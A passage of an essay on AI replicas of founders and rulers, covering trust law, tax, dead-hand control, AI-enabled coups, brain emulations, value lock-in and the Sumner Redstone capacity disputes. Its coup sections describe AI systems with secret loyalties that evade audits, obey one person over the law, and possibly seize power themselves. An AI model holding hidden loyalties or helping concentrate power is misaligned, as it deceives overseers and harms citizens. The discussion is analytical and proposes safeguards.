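But an overall score could mislead the court. Suppose the man tests the software on 200 yes-or-no questions, of which 180 are easy and 20 are hard. It gets 162 of the easy questions and 8 of the hard ones right, for a score of 85%. Trustees rarely need help with easy questions, so they are more likely to ask hard ones. The software gets only 40% of those right, which is worse than guessing at random.

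Trustees should treat the founder's recorded answers differently from the replica's predictions. If she once said that a grandchild she didn't know about should be included as a beneficiary, that is direct evidence of her wishes. If nobody asked her, the replica's answer is a guess, and trustees need to know how accurately it has predicted her answers to similar questions.

A replica's voice and face could make that guess seem more reliable than it is. In May 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey address his killer at the killer's sentencing. According to The Yale Review's *When AI Speaks for the Dead*, Pelkey's sister had written the words, and the judge called the message "genuine". The court wasn't interpreting a will or trust, so the case is not a precedent for settlor-trained AI, but a judge or trustee could easily react to a founder's replica in the same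 way.

### Must trustees think for themselves?

Even a perfect prediction of what the founder wanted doesn't settle what her trustee should do, because the trustee also has duties to the beneficiaries. In *AI and trusteeship*, Lloyd Brown argues that AI can't be a trustee or any other fiduciary (someone with a legal duty of loyalty to another person) because a court couldn't hold it accountable. English trustees may delegate some of their functions, but only to legal persons. In Brown's view, trustees may use AI for operational tasks such as keeping records and calculating each beneficiary's share, but they must make discretionary decisions themselves.

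An English trustee may therefore take a replica's answer into account, but following it blindly would probably be a breach of trust. In one of Brown's cases, a man's estate included 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. His wife was entitled to 46 eightieths of them and five other beneficiaries to the rest. After she died, her heir asked for her portion, which would have given him about 57% of the company. Because a controlling stake is worth more than the same shares sold separately, the court held that the trustees should sell all the shares and divide the money, so that everyone got a fair part of the value. A replica of the owner might have said that he wanted his wife's heir to run the hotel, but unless the will gave the heir that right, the trustees would still have had to treat the other beneficiaries fairly.

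Brown adds that such judgements are beyond AI's current capabilities. This is the weaker part of his argument, because current models can easily explain why a controlling stake is worth more. His point about accountability would apply even to software with perfect judgement. Anselmo Reyes, one of the scholars Brown criticises, thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee with the help of human protectors. Brown replies that this would still not give AI legal personality or relieve human trustees of their responsibilities.

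American law may give trustees more room on investments. In most states, a trustee can delegate investment decisions to an agent if she chooses the agent carefully, defines its task and monitors its work. Palkowski notes in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, the model for these laws, doesn't define "agent", and argues that an AI could be one. Relying on the AI passively would still be a breach. But the act requires the agent to take reasonable care, and software can't owe anyone a legal duty. Palkowski's argument also covers only investments, so it doesn't show that a trustee can let a replica decide which grandchild gets money.

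Delaware law is more permissive still because it lets a trust's terms reduce or remove most of a trustee's duties. The terms can't excuse wilful misconduct, but the Delaware Code defines this narrowly. The definition covers malice, fraud and seeking an unconscionable advantage, but not recklessness or gross negligence. A trustee also isn't liable for relying in good faith on an express term. If a Delaware trust's terms required the trustee to follow a replica, she might not be liable for doing so without much thought.

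Suppose Maya Lind's trust requires her daughter, the trustee, to sell shares in Larch, the invented company from earlier, only when Lind's replica recommends it. The replica keeps advising her to hold the shares, and they lose half their value. An English court would ask whether the daughter had used reasonable care and skill, and would not excuse her just because she had followed the replica. A Delaware court might well excuse her for that reason.

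Lind wouldn't need a replica just to keep the shares in the trust, because in Delaware a term telling the trustee to keep property the settlor put into the trust removes any duty to diversify it. The replica would matter when it recommended an exception, such as selling a tenth of the shares to pay for a grandchild's medical treatment.

### Who could hold anyone responsible?

A founder can divide a trustee's job so that nobody is clearly accountable for the decision to follow the replica. According to *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026), 47 states allow trust directors. In many of them, the director need not be a fiduciary, and the trustee isn't liable for following the director's instructions. Erskine, a lawyer who advises wealthy families, imagines a trust whose director lets an AI move investments without checking its decisions. The AI loses money, but the director owes no fiduciary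 duty, the trustee was only following instructions, and the AI isn't a legal person. The beneficiaries don't complain because nobody has told them the trust exists.

Erskine's example is hypothetical, but several of its elements are legal in Delaware. The Delaware Code allows advisers and protectors who aren't fiduciaries. It also lets a founder keep beneficiaries uninformed for a period, such as until they reach a certain age. A representative may act for them during that period, so whether anyone challenges the replica's advice could depend on whom the founder chooses as representative. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) describes such silent trusts as part of a wider move towards private control of trusts, in which beneficiaries know less and courts have less oversight.

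A trust with no human beneficiaries is even harder to police. A founder might want one to keep the replica running, since somebody has to pay for computing and move the replica to a new model when the old one is withdrawn. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, considers a similar case, a trust to maintain an AI companion forever, and thinks current American law most likely permits it.

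Crawford argues that trusts were required to have beneficiaries mainly so that someone could enforce them. A replica can't do that, because software can't sue. Delaware lets the founder of a purpose trust name people to enforce it, including people who aren't yet born. But if the trustee follows the founder's replica, and the enforcer asks the same replica whether the trustee is behaving properly, nobody independently checks the replica's advice.

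Delaware courts also generally can't change such a trust's purpose until the purpose is unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose the law recognises. A trust that spent $50 million a year maintaining a founder's replica might be wasteful without meeting either condition. Crawford proposes that purpose trusts have stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits and caps on the resources people can put into them.

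### Tax and creditors

A founder who keeps too much control over a trust could lose its tax advantages. Suppose she puts shares worth $50 million into a trust, and they are worth $300 million when she dies. The growth is normally free of estate tax if she has given up the shares, but if she has kept the power to decide who benefits, the whole $300 million could count as part of her estate. At 40%, the tax could be as much as $120 million.

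According to Impert's *A Review of Grantor Trusts* (2014), the tax authority could argue that a founder controls a power to add beneficiaries even when someone else holds it, if that person is subservient to the founder, such as a child or employee. An LLC manager whose contract requires obedience to the founder's replica seems at least as subservient.

The risk is probably greatest while the founder is alive and can retrain the replica, because each change could amount to a new instruction to the trustee. The tax authority would have a weaker case if the trustee couldn't consult the replica until after her death.

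Too much control by the founder can also weaken a trust's protection against creditors and other claimants, who may argue that the founder never really gave the property away. The New Zealand law firm Edmonds Judd warns that a trust is open to challenge if its settlor, trustees and beneficiaries aren't separate enough. Records showing that the trustee always obeyed a living founder's replica would support such a challenge. A founder who wants the usual benefits of a trust therefore has good reason to let the trustee overrule the replica.

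### Algorithmic dead hands

Zachary Catanzaro, a law professor at St. Thomas University in Florida, thinks replicas justify stricter limits on dead-hand control, the power people keep over their property after they die. In *Algorithmic Dead Hands* (2024), he argues that AI could give the dead unprecedented control over their property and heirs, creating "a novel breed of perpetuities". He says the reforms that weakened the old limits did not anticipate technology that could keep a dead person's intentions active. He fears that property will become impossible to sell and that wealth will be extremely concentrated. He wants lawmakers to reconsider their efforts to weaken or abolish the rule against perpetuities and other such limits.

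Restoring the rule would help against trusts designed to last 1,000 years. It would help much less against a replica that guides a company for the first few decades after its founder's death, because the traditional rule allowed trusts to last about a century. It also wouldn't affect heirs who own their shares outright and choose to follow the replica.

*Which the Deader Hand*, an article opposing an earlier attempt to revive such rules, argues that the rule against perpetuities is too crude for a problem that needs a precise tool. A more precise limit would apply to the replica itself. In Schafer's play *Digital Pharaohs*, voters decide whether to delete all "legacy AIs" 20 years after their owners' deaths. A milder law could let families keep and consult the replica but end any legal duty to follow it after 20 years.

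### Instructions that never go out of date

A replica seems to free a founder from choosing between precise instructions and lasting ones, because it can answer each new question precisely.

Making a trust follow its founder's replica could remove an important check on the dead, since courts often step in when a trust's terms have stopped working. Suppose Maya Lind had told her trustees to use their votes to keep Larch's factory in her home town. Forty years later the town has too few workers, and a court lets the trustees drop the condition and choose a site themselves. If the terms had instead told them to ask Lind's replica, it could recommend another small town nearby. Those terms would still be workable, so the trustees would have less reason to go to court and less chance of winning.

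The replica would be worse at preserving Lind's own judgement. Schafer's proposal assumes that people's values stay the same while circumstances change, an assumption he calls highly unrealistic. If Lind had lived another 40 years, she might have stopped caring about small towns. Edwards and colleagues consider an AI that keeps learning after its owner dies, but it would then be learning from other people.

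Some checks on the founder's control would remain. A replica of Joseph Pulitzer might have told his sons whether to sell his failing newspaper, but it couldn't have paid the newspaper's debts. In a dispute like the one over Beryl Buck's fortune, each side could train its own replica on the same letters and get a different answer. The judge would then have to interpret the donor's wishes in the usual way, with the replicas' answers as additional evidence.

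On balance, requiring trustees to follow a replica seems unwise. The living would lose the chance to reconsider old instructions, even though nobody could confirm that the replica's answers were those the founder would have given. An advisory replica avoids most of this problem because trustees can stop using it when its advice no longer makes sense.

### When heirs don't learn to decide

A replica could also harm the people it was meant to help. Annino (2026), who has advised wealthy families for more than 40 years, observes in *The Fifth Inheritance* that one generation has always had to stop making decisions so that the next could learn to make them. She imagines a family council that asks an AI model of the grandmother a difficult question. She thinks the important thing is whether anyone in the room feels free to disagree with its answer.

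She accepts that a replica could preserve useful experience that families usually lose when a founder dies. A granddaughter who has never negotiated a loan could ask it how her grandmother dealt with banks. The granddaughter would learn more if it described past negotiations and the reasons for each choice than if it only told her which loan to take.

A founder could write the trust so that the replica's role shrinks over time. For the first five years, the trustees might have to consult the replica on major decisions, without being bound by its advice. For the next five, they could consult it only after reaching a provisional decision, and after that they could decide whether to keep it. By then the heirs would have made some serious decisions themselves, and probably a few mistakes that the founder would have avoided.

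## Could replicas help one person keep control of a state?

A replica would probably add little to a living ruler's hold on a state. AI systems that simply obeyed the ruler could do much more, because they could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A replica would matter most after the ruler's death, and only if armed people or machines kept obeying it. No state has yet handed its army and civil service to AI, so the evidence comes from the history of human rulers and arguments about future systems.

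### Why rulers need supporters

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and allies to collect taxes, arrest the opposition and guard the palace, and any of them can refuse. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues describe this dependence with two quantities. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

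Selectorate theory, as their approach is known, explains why a small coalition is cheap to keep loyal. Suppose a ruler has revenue R to share out, and one supporter thinks about joining a challenger. The supporter has a W/S chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, and each place there is worth R/W. The expected reward for changing sides is therefore

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

If the ruler has $10 billion to share, a selectorate of 100,000 and a coalition of 1,000, the ruler has to offer each supporter slightly more than $100,000. The ruler spends about $100 million on loyalty and keeps the remaining 99% of the money.

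If AI did the work of 990 of those supporters, the cost would fall to about $1 million. The ruler already keeps $9.9 billion, so the saving matters much less than having 990 fewer people who could help to overthrow the ruler. The simple version of the theory also assumes that supporters have no power of their own once they are dismissed. Many generals and business owners do, which makes them more dangerous to dismiss.

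Rulers have good reason to fear the people closest to them. Most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so in ways their constitutions didn't provide for, and members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those departures. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites these figures to explain why succession is so difficult for autocrats.

### The danger of naming an heir

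Supporters want to know who will reward them when the ruler is gone. If there is no heir, they expect a power struggle and may start it early. Naming an heir reassures them but creates what political scientists call the crown-prince problem. The heir will take power as soon as the ruler dies, and can gather allies while waiting.

A much younger heir has time to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

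| Who inherited the throne | Average age gap between ruler and successor | Average reign | Rulers deposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eldest son | 22.3 years | 21.6 years | 16% |
| Someone the elite elected | 15.3 years | 12.4 years | 49% |
| The ruler's eldest brother | 9.6 years | 9.1 years | 57% |

Inheritance by the eldest son spread during centuries when the murder of kings was becoming rarer anyway, so these raw percentages can't show how much of the difference it caused. After accounting for the period and the growth of parliaments, the two researchers still concluded that inheritance by the eldest son made rulers substantially safer. In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, they found that successions after a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war.

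As an heir, a replica of the ruler would reassure supporters that the next government would favour the same people as this one, and it would gain nothing from the ruler's early death. But its operator might gain a great deal. If the elite had agreed to obey the replica after the ruler died, anyone who could change its instructions would have a crown prince's motive to hasten that death. A ruler might therefore prefer a young operator, for the same reason that kings were safer with young heirs.

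A replica would probably have its best chance in a regime built around one person. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), the political scientist Jason Brownlee studied 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War. Elites accepted the ruler's son as heir when they had never chosen a ruler through a party. Where the ruler had risen through a party, the successor usually came from the party too. Party officials who already know how to choose a leader would have little use for a replica of the last one.

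Even an heir who promises continuity may abandon it. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, and the prince promised to keep the regime. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos led Spain to democracy. A replica of Franco could have objected, but to stop the king it would have needed soldiers willing to obey it instead of him.

### How AI could replace supporters

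Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free a ruler from depending on other people. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots. They describe three dangers:

- Singular loyalty, which means that an AI workforce obeys one person and not the law or the institution. Human soldiers have often refused to fire on their fellow citizens, but these systems would not.
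- Secret loyalty, which means that an AI appears to serve an institution while it advances somebody else's interests.
- Exclusive access, which means that a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

An army loyal to one person could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a country facing a powerful rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, who is formally commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow orders from the top. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so the robots would obey some illegal orders.

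Davidson and colleagues think secret loyalties are more likely to start inside an AI company. A chief executive whose researchers were all obedient AI systems could have them make the next generation secretly loyal too. That generation would help build later ones, including some that armies and governments buy. A company's leader could thus gain power over a state without holding public office. In April 2025, the three researchers thought it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, but they expected it to become easier as AI did more of the AI research.

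AI wouldn't have to replace a whole army for a coup to succeed. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stood aside. An elected leader with exclusive access to AI could also gain power without using troops, by using its superior legal and political advice to win elections by large margins and then remove checks on executive power one by one.

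Replicas would most plausibly help a ruler keep control by weakening people's power to refuse orders or work. A ruler who doesn't need human soldiers doesn't have to persuade them to obey, and strikes lose much of their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs. It is less certain that any ruler would reach that point, because people would first have to build, buy and install the systems.

### What a replica adds to obedient AI

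None of these dangers requires a replica. A robot guard doesn't have to think like the president to keep protesters out of the palace. Obedient AI would be enough to suppress a mutiny, watch officials or keep the power stations running during a strike, as long as the ruler could give the orders.

A replica becomes useful when nobody can ask the ruler. Suppose a border unit finds armed strangers while the president is under anaesthetic. An obedient system would have to wait, follow a standing order or guess. A replica could estimate what the president would want, though a wrong answer might start a war. A living ruler could cover most such absences by naming a deputy, so the replica's advantage is that the ruler doesn't have to trust a deputy.

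Replicas could also make decisions more consistent, but imitating the ruler contributes less to this than it seems. If one model staffs 10,000 government offices, its copies will tend to interpret a vague decree in the same way whether or not they imitate anyone. Imitation should only bring that shared interpretation closer to the ruler's.

A familiar voice may help persuade citizens that a government has a right to rule. Vladimir Zhirinovsky's party and Imran Khan's party both saw some value in a leader's artificial voice, but neither voice gave anyone control of a state. A replica might have more authority if the ruler had publicly told supporters to obey it, though people would still have to believe that nobody had tampered with it.

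The largest difference comes when the ruler dies. If the machines obey only one person, whoever they obey next gains control of the whole apparatus at once. This worsens the crown-prince problem, the risk that a named heir will try to seize power early, because the heir would no longer need to win over the generals one by one. A ruler might try to avoid this risk by telling the machines to obey a replica.

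How much a replica could lengthen a ruler's control depends on what else threatens that control. Suppose a ruler has an 8% chance of being overthrown each year and a 2% chance of dying. If those chances stay constant, the ruler's control lasts an average of 1 ÷ (0.08 + 0.02) = 10 more years. The table compares this ruler with one whose obedient AI has cut the risk of overthrow to 0.5% a year. The second column assumes that after the ruler dies, everyone obeys the replica and the replica remains perfectly faithful.

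| Yearly risk of overthrow | Control ends at death | A replica takes over at death |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.5% | 40 years | 200 years |

The numbers are invented, but an estimate for real dictators supports the same conclusion. The researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Rivals remove most dictators before old age ends their rule. A replica would therefore do little for an ordinary dictator, but it would greatly help one whom obedient AI had already made almost impossible to overthrow.

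### Copied minds

Before today's chatbots existed, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considered how a government could be staffed with copies of one trusted mind. The copies would be emulations, software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. An emulation's owners could test it thoroughly for loyalty, save it in that state, and run billions of copies as soldiers, police and civil servants. They could replace each copy with a fresh one after a short spell of work, before experience could weaken its loyalty.

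This would work only if the copies accepted being deleted. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of copies that would sacrifice themselves for a common aim. He thought competition would favour such groups because they would be more productive. He also saw that a government made up of such copies could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in "Shulman On Superorgs", a 2011 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. Teams and firms share values to a degree that nations never have, and he saw no reason to think that copying minds would change this on the largest scale. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. If the owners keep returning to a single version, it may do each job worse than a copy that had specialised in it. Hanson added that workers can coordinate through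 property rights, contracts and trade without sharing one set of values.

His objection is strong against a government that has to compete. A police force that forgets last month's cases would be easy for criminals to exploit, and an army that resets its officers would learn slowly from defeat. The objection is weaker against a ruler with no serious competitors, who could tolerate much inefficiency in return for loyalty.

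Today's replicas are trained to copy patterns in what a ruler has said and written. An emulation would copy the brain that produces the ruler's decisions, including plans the ruler has never told anyone. If a dictator praises a general in every speech while secretly planning to arrest him, a replica trained on those speeches would still treat the general as an ally, because only an emulation would contain the plan.

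An emulation would also inherit the dictator's ambition, whereas an imitation doesn't have to want anything for itself. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Finnveden and Jess Riedel, points out that people care partly about themselves in particular, so copies of one person could come into conflict. A dictator who made 1,000 emulations of himself might create 1,000 rivals who knew his methods.

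Nobody has emulated a human brain, but a technical roadmap that Shulman cited suggested it might be feasible by the middle of this century. Part of his argument already applies to language models, because a developer can start any number of identical copies from the same saved weights and reset them at will, though copying a model doesn't make it resemble the ruler.

### Could one set of values last for millions of years?

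Lock-in occurs when one set of values or rulers becomes very hard to displace. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in technically possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution made of such systems would need to preserve its values, carry them out faithfully and defend itself.

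The institution could store a mind that answers questions instead of relying on a written text. This could be an emulation, or an AI that had learned the founders' views in great detail and kept enough data to predict what they would have thought. The second is effectively a replica of them. The institution could also store an impersonal goal, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, so lock-in doesn't depend on imitating anybody.

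Computers can protect stored information extremely well. Suppose each copy of a single digit in a file has a 1% chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. If the software keeps three copies and uses the majority, the chance of a wrong result is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies it is about 0.00001. Keeping the copies in distant places would protect them from earthquakes and fires.

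A majority vote among the copies can correct damage to them, but not mistakes in the original replica. If that replica was wrong about the ruler's attitude to a minority on the day it was finished, every copy would contain the same mistake, and the vote could preserve it for a million years.

Carrying out the values is harder because the systems have to keep learning about a changing world, and learning might change their values. The proposed remedy resembles Shulman's. For a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and give it only the information it needs. Several copies could be given the facts in different orders and their conclusions compared. Less experienced systems could supervise more experienced ones and report any apparent shift in their aims. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could keep it from them, and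 in the extreme it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

A ruler who wanted to be remembered as wise might dislike that last option, because it would keep the ruler's values from changing by preventing anyone from examining them, which the ruler is unlikely to have done while alive.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument about defence requires most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to create the institution and give it the means to protect itself, which is a very demanding condition. With uncontested dominance and any number of loyal AI systems, the institution could watch potential rivals and rebuild after almost any disaster. Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, with alien civilisations as the main threat to it. They claim that such a lasting institution is feasible, not that it is likely, and they are less sure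 about keeping the systems' values stable than about storage or defence.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this might be the most important century in history, also had doubts about lock-in. In a 2021 Cold Takes post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed it among the weakest points of his own case, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later made a much fuller argument, but nobody can test a claim about a million years of stability.

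### Rivals, reluctant elites and outside shocks

Regimes have usually ended because foreign powers intervened, leaders died, new technologies changed how people lived, or insiders rebelled. Obedient AI would mainly protect a regime against rebellion, and a replica would mainly protect it against the consequences of its leader's death. Neither would stop a foreign army. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after 12 years, and a faithful replica of him would not have prevented that defeat.

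A ruler's rivals would also have AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that this makes a takeover harder, and that the risk is greatest when one project is far ahead of the others. But they argue that a company's leaders might hide how capable their best systems are, and that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage. They also think a serious risk would remain even if several companies had similarly capable systems. For a head of state, the important advantage may be in weapons, because an opposition party with an equally capable AI adviser would still be unable to resist an army of obedient robots.

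Foreign rivals may do little to protect citizens from a domestic tyrant, but they can force the tyrant's state to keep changing. A state run by a replica that was never updated would slowly fall behind them, and updating the replica would weaken the dead ruler's control.

The elite might refuse to take orders from a machine, especially one that imitates a dead man. Human officers can ignore it while they command the troops, but their refusal matters much less once robots have replaced those troops. The critical period is the transition, when generals can see that each new shipment of robots weakens their position and still have enough soldiers to resist. A ruler who planned to reduce the winning coalition from 1,000 people to ten would give 990 of them a reason to act against the ruler first.

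Davidson and colleagues answer that the change may not look like a seizure of power. Competition with other countries gives armies a legitimate reason to automate, and a war or a pandemic may leave little time for scrutiny. Each step could seem reasonable to the generals who approve it. This is plausible for a living leader who can point to a crisis, but a legitimate reason to make an army obey a leader who had died would be much harder to find.

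A replica also has no legal title to rule. Constitutions specify who takes over when a president dies, and if a court or parliament recognised the lawful successor, officials would have somebody else to obey. A dictator could change the constitution in advance, but this would work only if people, or AI systems trained to respect the law, kept obeying it after the dictator could no longer punish them.

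The ruler could also lose control to the AI. Davidson and colleagues warn that if developers failed to give an AI the aims they intended, it might help with a coup and later take power for itself. A replica might then go on speaking in the ruler's voice even though neither the ruler nor the operator was in control.

### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, no matter who gives them. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several human officers or require several people's approval.

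Law-abiding AI would be a better safeguard against a dead ruler's replica than against a living president, because lawyers could not easily argue that a dead president is still commander-in-chief. A living president has real authority and can defend an illegal order with plausible legal arguments. Lawyers disagree about who is right in most constitutional crises, and an AI would have to choose between them.

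When the law is unclear, someone has to decide what it means, and each way of deciding gives power to somebody. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules privately intended, they could have hidden some of their aims. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, a clever adviser may find an unforeseen loophole. Davidson and colleagues offer no complete solution, but they suggest testing the rules on a vast number of strange and contested cases before anyone relies on them.

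Audits for secret loyalties would look for hidden aims by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Outside auditors would need extensive access, and they might have much weaker AI than the company they were examining. If the company's own AI helped with the audit, it might have the same secret loyalty.

In such an audit, an auditor could look for traces of a change that gave a replica a secret loyalty to its operator while it supposedly speaks for a ruler. It would be harder to tell a deliberate distortion from an honest error, particularly after the ruler's death.

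Buying from several suppliers would keep one company's hidden loyalty from spreading through a whole army. It would help less if all the suppliers had designed their products with the same company's AI, since the products could then share a hidden loyalty or a security flaw. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different suppliers to use AI from independent projects. They also warn against merging AI development into a single national project, because no outsider would then be capable enough to check it. They accept that a merger might reduce other risks, such as theft by a foreign government.

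AI developers publish rules, often called model specs, for how their models should behave. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that these rules weren't designed with coups in mind. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 instructs them to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

A published rule lets outsiders notice when a model breaks it. It protects much less against a chief executive who can use an internal version of the model without the usual limits or have the model retrained. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security measures that bind the most senior people in a company, records of how staff use the models, and protection for whistleblowers. Similarly, they think AI should not help executives at ordinary companies escape oversight by their boards and shareholders.

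A determined leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. The three researchers concede this but think the safeguards would still be worth having. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and removing a measure that works well and imposes little burden would attract attention. They also expect that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. Powerful people who don't know which of them will get that opportunity have a reason to agree now to deny it to everyone.

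Any AI system that controls weapons or essential services should also stop accepting orders in a leader's name when the leader dies or loses capacity, and wait for the lawful successor. This rule would be simple to write, but someone independent of the leader's staff would have to confirm the death or incapacity, because a convincing replica could help the staff hide it.

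## Who controls the replica?

Whoever runs a leader's replica can change its answers, often without altering anything the leader wrote. This is the main objection to the idea that replicas extend a leader's control. The problem is older than AI. People have often gained power by speaking for a leader who couldn't contradict them.

### Where an answer can change

Different people usually control the documents, instructions, model and questions that shape a replica's answers, and the leader's death changes who they are.

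| What someone can change | Who controls it while the leader is alive | Who controls it after the leader's death |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The leader, or staff who collect them | The institution for work records, the heirs for private papers |
| Instructions | The leader, or staff who set up the replica | The institution, the heirs or a trustee |
| Model version | The AI supplier, unless the operator holds a copy | The same |
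| Questions | Employees and directors | Directors, trustees and heirs |
| Which answers others see | Whoever consults the replica | The same |

A replica built from genuine documents can still misrepresent a leader if others are withheld. Suppose Maya Lind, founder of the fictional company Larch, defended its oldest factory for 20 years, then decided in the last two years of her life that Larch should sell it. If her heirs withhold her last notebooks, her replica will probably defend the factory.

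The wording of a question is harder to police, because a person can change it without touching the software. A director could ask Lind's replica whether to sell a factory that loses $3 million a year, or whether to give up the factory where she started the company. Both descriptions could be true of the same factory, and the replica may well answer the two questions differently.

These choices multiply. With three reasonable sets of documents, three sets of instructions, two models and four wordings, an operator has

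3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72

ways to put the same matter to the replica. If only four of them produce an answer in favour of the sale, an operator who wants to sell can try all 72 in private and show the board one of the four. The operator would not have to forge anything.

An AI supplier has less reason to care what one company's replica recommends, but a single update could change thousands of replicas. Someone who trains the model could also build a preference into its weights that nobody would find by reading the documents and instructions. This would be much like the secret loyalties that could help someone seize a state.

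A living leader, such as Toru Nakashima at SMBC, can catch some of these changes by reading the replica's answers. After the leader dies, the people who check the replica may be the same people who run it.

### Sumner Redstone's "yes" and "no"

People fought for years over whether instructions in the name of the American media owner Sumner Redstone were really his, even though he never had an AI replica. He controlled about 80% of the votes at both Viacom and CBS through his family's holding company, National Amusements. At CBS, those votes came with only 10.3% of the equity, according to the Delaware judge Andre Bouchard's ruling in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018).

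Redstone's shares in National Amusements were in a trust. Seven trustees would take control of them by majority vote if he died or was legally found to be mentally incapacitated. Philippe Dauman, then Viacom's chief executive and one of the seven, explained this to investors in December 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Viacom CEO Philippe Dauman explains Sumner Redstone succession planning*.

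Redstone's health had declined sharply in 2014, the year he turned 91. A shareholder alleged that he joined CBS board meetings by telephone and said only "Hello Everyone", and said nothing at three of the four meetings in 2015. CBS paid him $10.75 million for 2014 (Bouchard, *Feuer v. Redstone*, 2018). The company settled the shareholder's lawsuit for $1.25 million (Insurance Journal, *CBS Settles $1.25M Investor Lawsuit over ‘Improper’ Redstone Compensation*, 2019).

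At home, a nurse interpreted what Sumner Redstone said. *The Disturbing Decline of Sumner Redstone (Part 1 of 3)* (Elkind and Jones, 2016) reported that nurses recorded in their logs that he sometimes slept through meetings while other directors believed he was listening.

By 2018 Sumner Redstone reportedly communicated mostly through grunts and an iPad that played his own recorded voice saying "yes", "no" and a profanity, according to Business Standard. His lawyers had maintained that he could answer questions with an iPad if people reduced them to simple ideas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sumner Redstone is declared incapacitated. Court doesn’t rule on media mogul’s competency* (2018). Someone who can answer only yes or no depends heavily on whoever words the questions, because he can reject a merger but can't easily propose different terms.

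The people around Redstone may also have controlled some of the information he received. A psychiatrist who examined him for an opponent's lawyers testified that relatives let him win sports bets by showing him recorded games, according to CNNMoney's *Sumner Redstone competency case tossed out by judge* (2016).

Dauman's public view of Redstone's mental capacity changed with his own position. In December 2015, he told investors that Redstone was in command of his faculties. In May 2016, a fax in Redstone's name removed Dauman and another old associate, George Abrams, as trustees. Dauman's spokesman said that Redstone lacked the capacity to do this and that his daughter, Shari Redstone, was unlawfully using his "name and signature". According to *Sumner Redstone Ousts Viacom CEO from Trust That Will Control Viacom* (Elkind, 2016), she replied that she supported her father's decisions and respected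 his authority to make them.

In an affidavit, Redstone called the claim that she had unduly influenced him "offensive and untrue", according to Fortune (2016). But the affidavit was weak evidence of his independence, because he could hardly have prepared it without help in his condition. The psychiatrist who described the sports bets said Redstone had dementia, while one from the University of California, Los Angeles, found him mentally competent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sumner Redstone says Philippe Dauman has ‘done a bad job running Viacom’* (2016).

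The main lawsuits ended as follows:

- **May 2016:** The Los Angeles judge David Cowan dismissed a case brought by Manuela Herzer, a former companion whom Redstone had removed as his health-care agent. In video testimony Redstone was often unintelligible, but he cursed Herzer repeatedly and clearly named his daughter as the person he wanted instead. Cowan said that the law presumed capacity and that Herzer's expert had not disproved it.
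- **August 2016:** Dauman and Abrams dropped their claims and left the trust, and Dauman stepped down at Viacom. A Massachusetts judge asked why they had suddenly stopped arguing that Redstone was incompetent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Viacom settlement approved after deal reached to protect Sumner Redstone’s granddaughter* (2016). Viacom had agreed to pay Dauman $72 million, according to a shareholder complaint summarised in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re CBS Corporation Stockholder Class Action and Derivative Litigation* (2021).
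- **September 2018:** CBS and the Redstones settled a dispute over a plan by CBS directors to cut the family's votes from about 80% to 17%. Bouchard had expressed "great skepticism" about Redstone's mental condition and ordered National Amusements to hand over documents about who controlled it, according to TheWrap's *CBS v the Redstones*.
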